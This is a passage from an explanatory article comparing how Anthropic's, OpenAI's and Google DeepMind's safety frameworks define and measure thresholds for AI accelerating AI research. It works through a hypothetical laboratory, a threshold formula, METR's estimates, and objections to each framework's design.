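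Even a clear determination that a model has reached the automated-research threshold would not force Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits at that point to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list that Anthropic describes as "ambitious but achievable". This is weaker than a commitment to reach those goals before training the next model. Rodriguez says that by the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

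Google DeepMind has published less about its levels for AI research. It found that Gemini 4 Argon had produced no significant end-to-end acceleration, which is relevant to acceleration level 1, but it based this finding on a survey of 12 senior staff. METR's objection to the small sample in Anthropic's survey would apply here too.

### One laboratory under three frameworks

Suppose a laboratory's models are improving twice as fast as before. Agents do most of the engineering, but the laboratory's researchers still choose the projects, interpret the results and approve every release. According to The Indian Express, METR describes Anthropic much like this.

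Under OpenAI's framework, the laboratory's best model would almost certainly be rated High, since it would be hard to double the pace of progress with a model less useful than a good engineering assistant. It would not be rated Critical, because a twofold speedup is well short of fivefold and nothing in the example suggests a superhuman research scientist.

Google DeepMind's acceleration level 1 would apply if the company considered a doubling substantial. The company probably would, because an earlier version of its framework gave twofold as an example. The automation level is harder to judge because it concerns what the model *could* do, and people may still be in charge only by choice. The laboratory would have to test whether agents could run one of its teams without help.

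Anthropic's early warning depends on how much of the doubling comes from AI. Let T be the new pace relative to the old one, and s the share of the increase that AI accounts for. Without AI, the pace would be 1 + (1 − s)(T − 1), so on KultureGeek's description the laboratory crosses the threshold when

T / (1 + (1 − s)(T − 1)) ≥ 2.

If AI accounts for the whole increase, doubling the rate of progress is just enough to reach the threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the left side is 2/1.2, or about 1.7, and the laboratory stays below the threshold. The laboratory would have to progress about 2.7 times as fast as before to cross it.

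METR's central figures for Anthropic, a pace of 1.9 and a share of 80%, give about 1.6. This seems to conflict with Cotra's reading and with the latest filing, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. With the share still at 80%, the ends of METR's wider range for the pace, 1.3 and 3, give 1.2 and 2.1. Rodriguez also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that Mythos's unusually large training run caused a one-off jump in the test scores, and that without that jump the pace is only 1.4 times the old one. That would give 1.3.

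The baseline matters as much. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's original wording refers to 2018–2024. If progress in METR's baseline period was already 1.3 times as fast as in the years before, then 1.9 times METR's baseline is about 2.5 times the earlier pace. Anthropic may therefore have crossed the threshold some time ago if it is compared with its distant past, but may not have crossed it if it is compared with a hypothetical Anthropic that has no AI.

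Some of these results would change at a laboratory where agents could replace an entire research team at the same cost, but a shortage of chips limited the overall speedup to 10%. This laboratory would reach Google DeepMind's automation level, but not its acceleration level or Anthropic's early warning. OpenAI would presumably rate the model High, and would have to decide whether agents that can replace an ordinary team are also superhuman.

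### Objections and replies

A company can observe a speedup only after it has begun, so a threshold based on effect may come too late. Anthropic concedes part of this in the filing of 2 November, warning that it failed to identify significant accelerations before they happened and may fail again. The speed test for OpenAI's Critical level has the same problem. It requires each new generation to take a fifth of the 2024 time, or about four weeks, for "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before it met the condition.

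Forecasts can partly offset this delay. METR recommended that Anthropic report leading indicators, and Anthropic's latest determination reportedly relies on the models the company expects to have next. OpenAI's definition of Critical also includes a capability that could appear before any speedup. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement, especially when the people making it would bear the burden of acting on it.

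Thresholds based on capability have the opposite weakness, because a model can cross one while it remains a tool. An excellent debugging assistant could reach High even if it never made the next model easier to build. OpenAI can reply that High is meant to come early, and that a false alarm does little harm when the response is better monitoring and security. That is a good reply as long as the response stays modest, but a false alarm would be disruptive if High required a pause. People may also take the rating less seriously now that it covers a chatbot for paying subscribers.

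A stricter capability threshold avoids such false alarms but can miss a real acceleration. A company that waits until AI can do all of a team's work may overlook agents that do 80% of it and have already made the whole laboratory much faster. This was METR's objection to the February report. Frameworks with both kinds of threshold, such as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, are less likely to miss either case.

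The companies also write the rules, choose the tests and announce the results themselves. They sometimes reach inconvenient conclusions, such as the High rating for Astra, and METR was free to publish its disagreement with Anthropic. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to examine the company, and Anthropic could redact what METR wrote about the acceleration. The prospectus may be a somewhat better check than a voluntary report, since investors can sue over false statements in it. It has its own bias, though, because companies about to sell shares have a reason to list every risk they can think of.

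Words such as "sustained" and "substantially" give the companies further room to interpret their thresholds. Anthropic's reports have denied a "sustained" doubling in the pace of progress. If "sustained" means six months, a laboratory working at double speed would make a year's worth of progress before the doubling counted. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" could mean that one automated team is enough or that AI must be able to replace every team. Some judgement is unavoidable when the best outside estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.3 to 3, and a more exact threshold would not make the measurements more exact. But a company could decide in advance which years to compare with, how many months a speedup must last, and who outside the company can see the figures.
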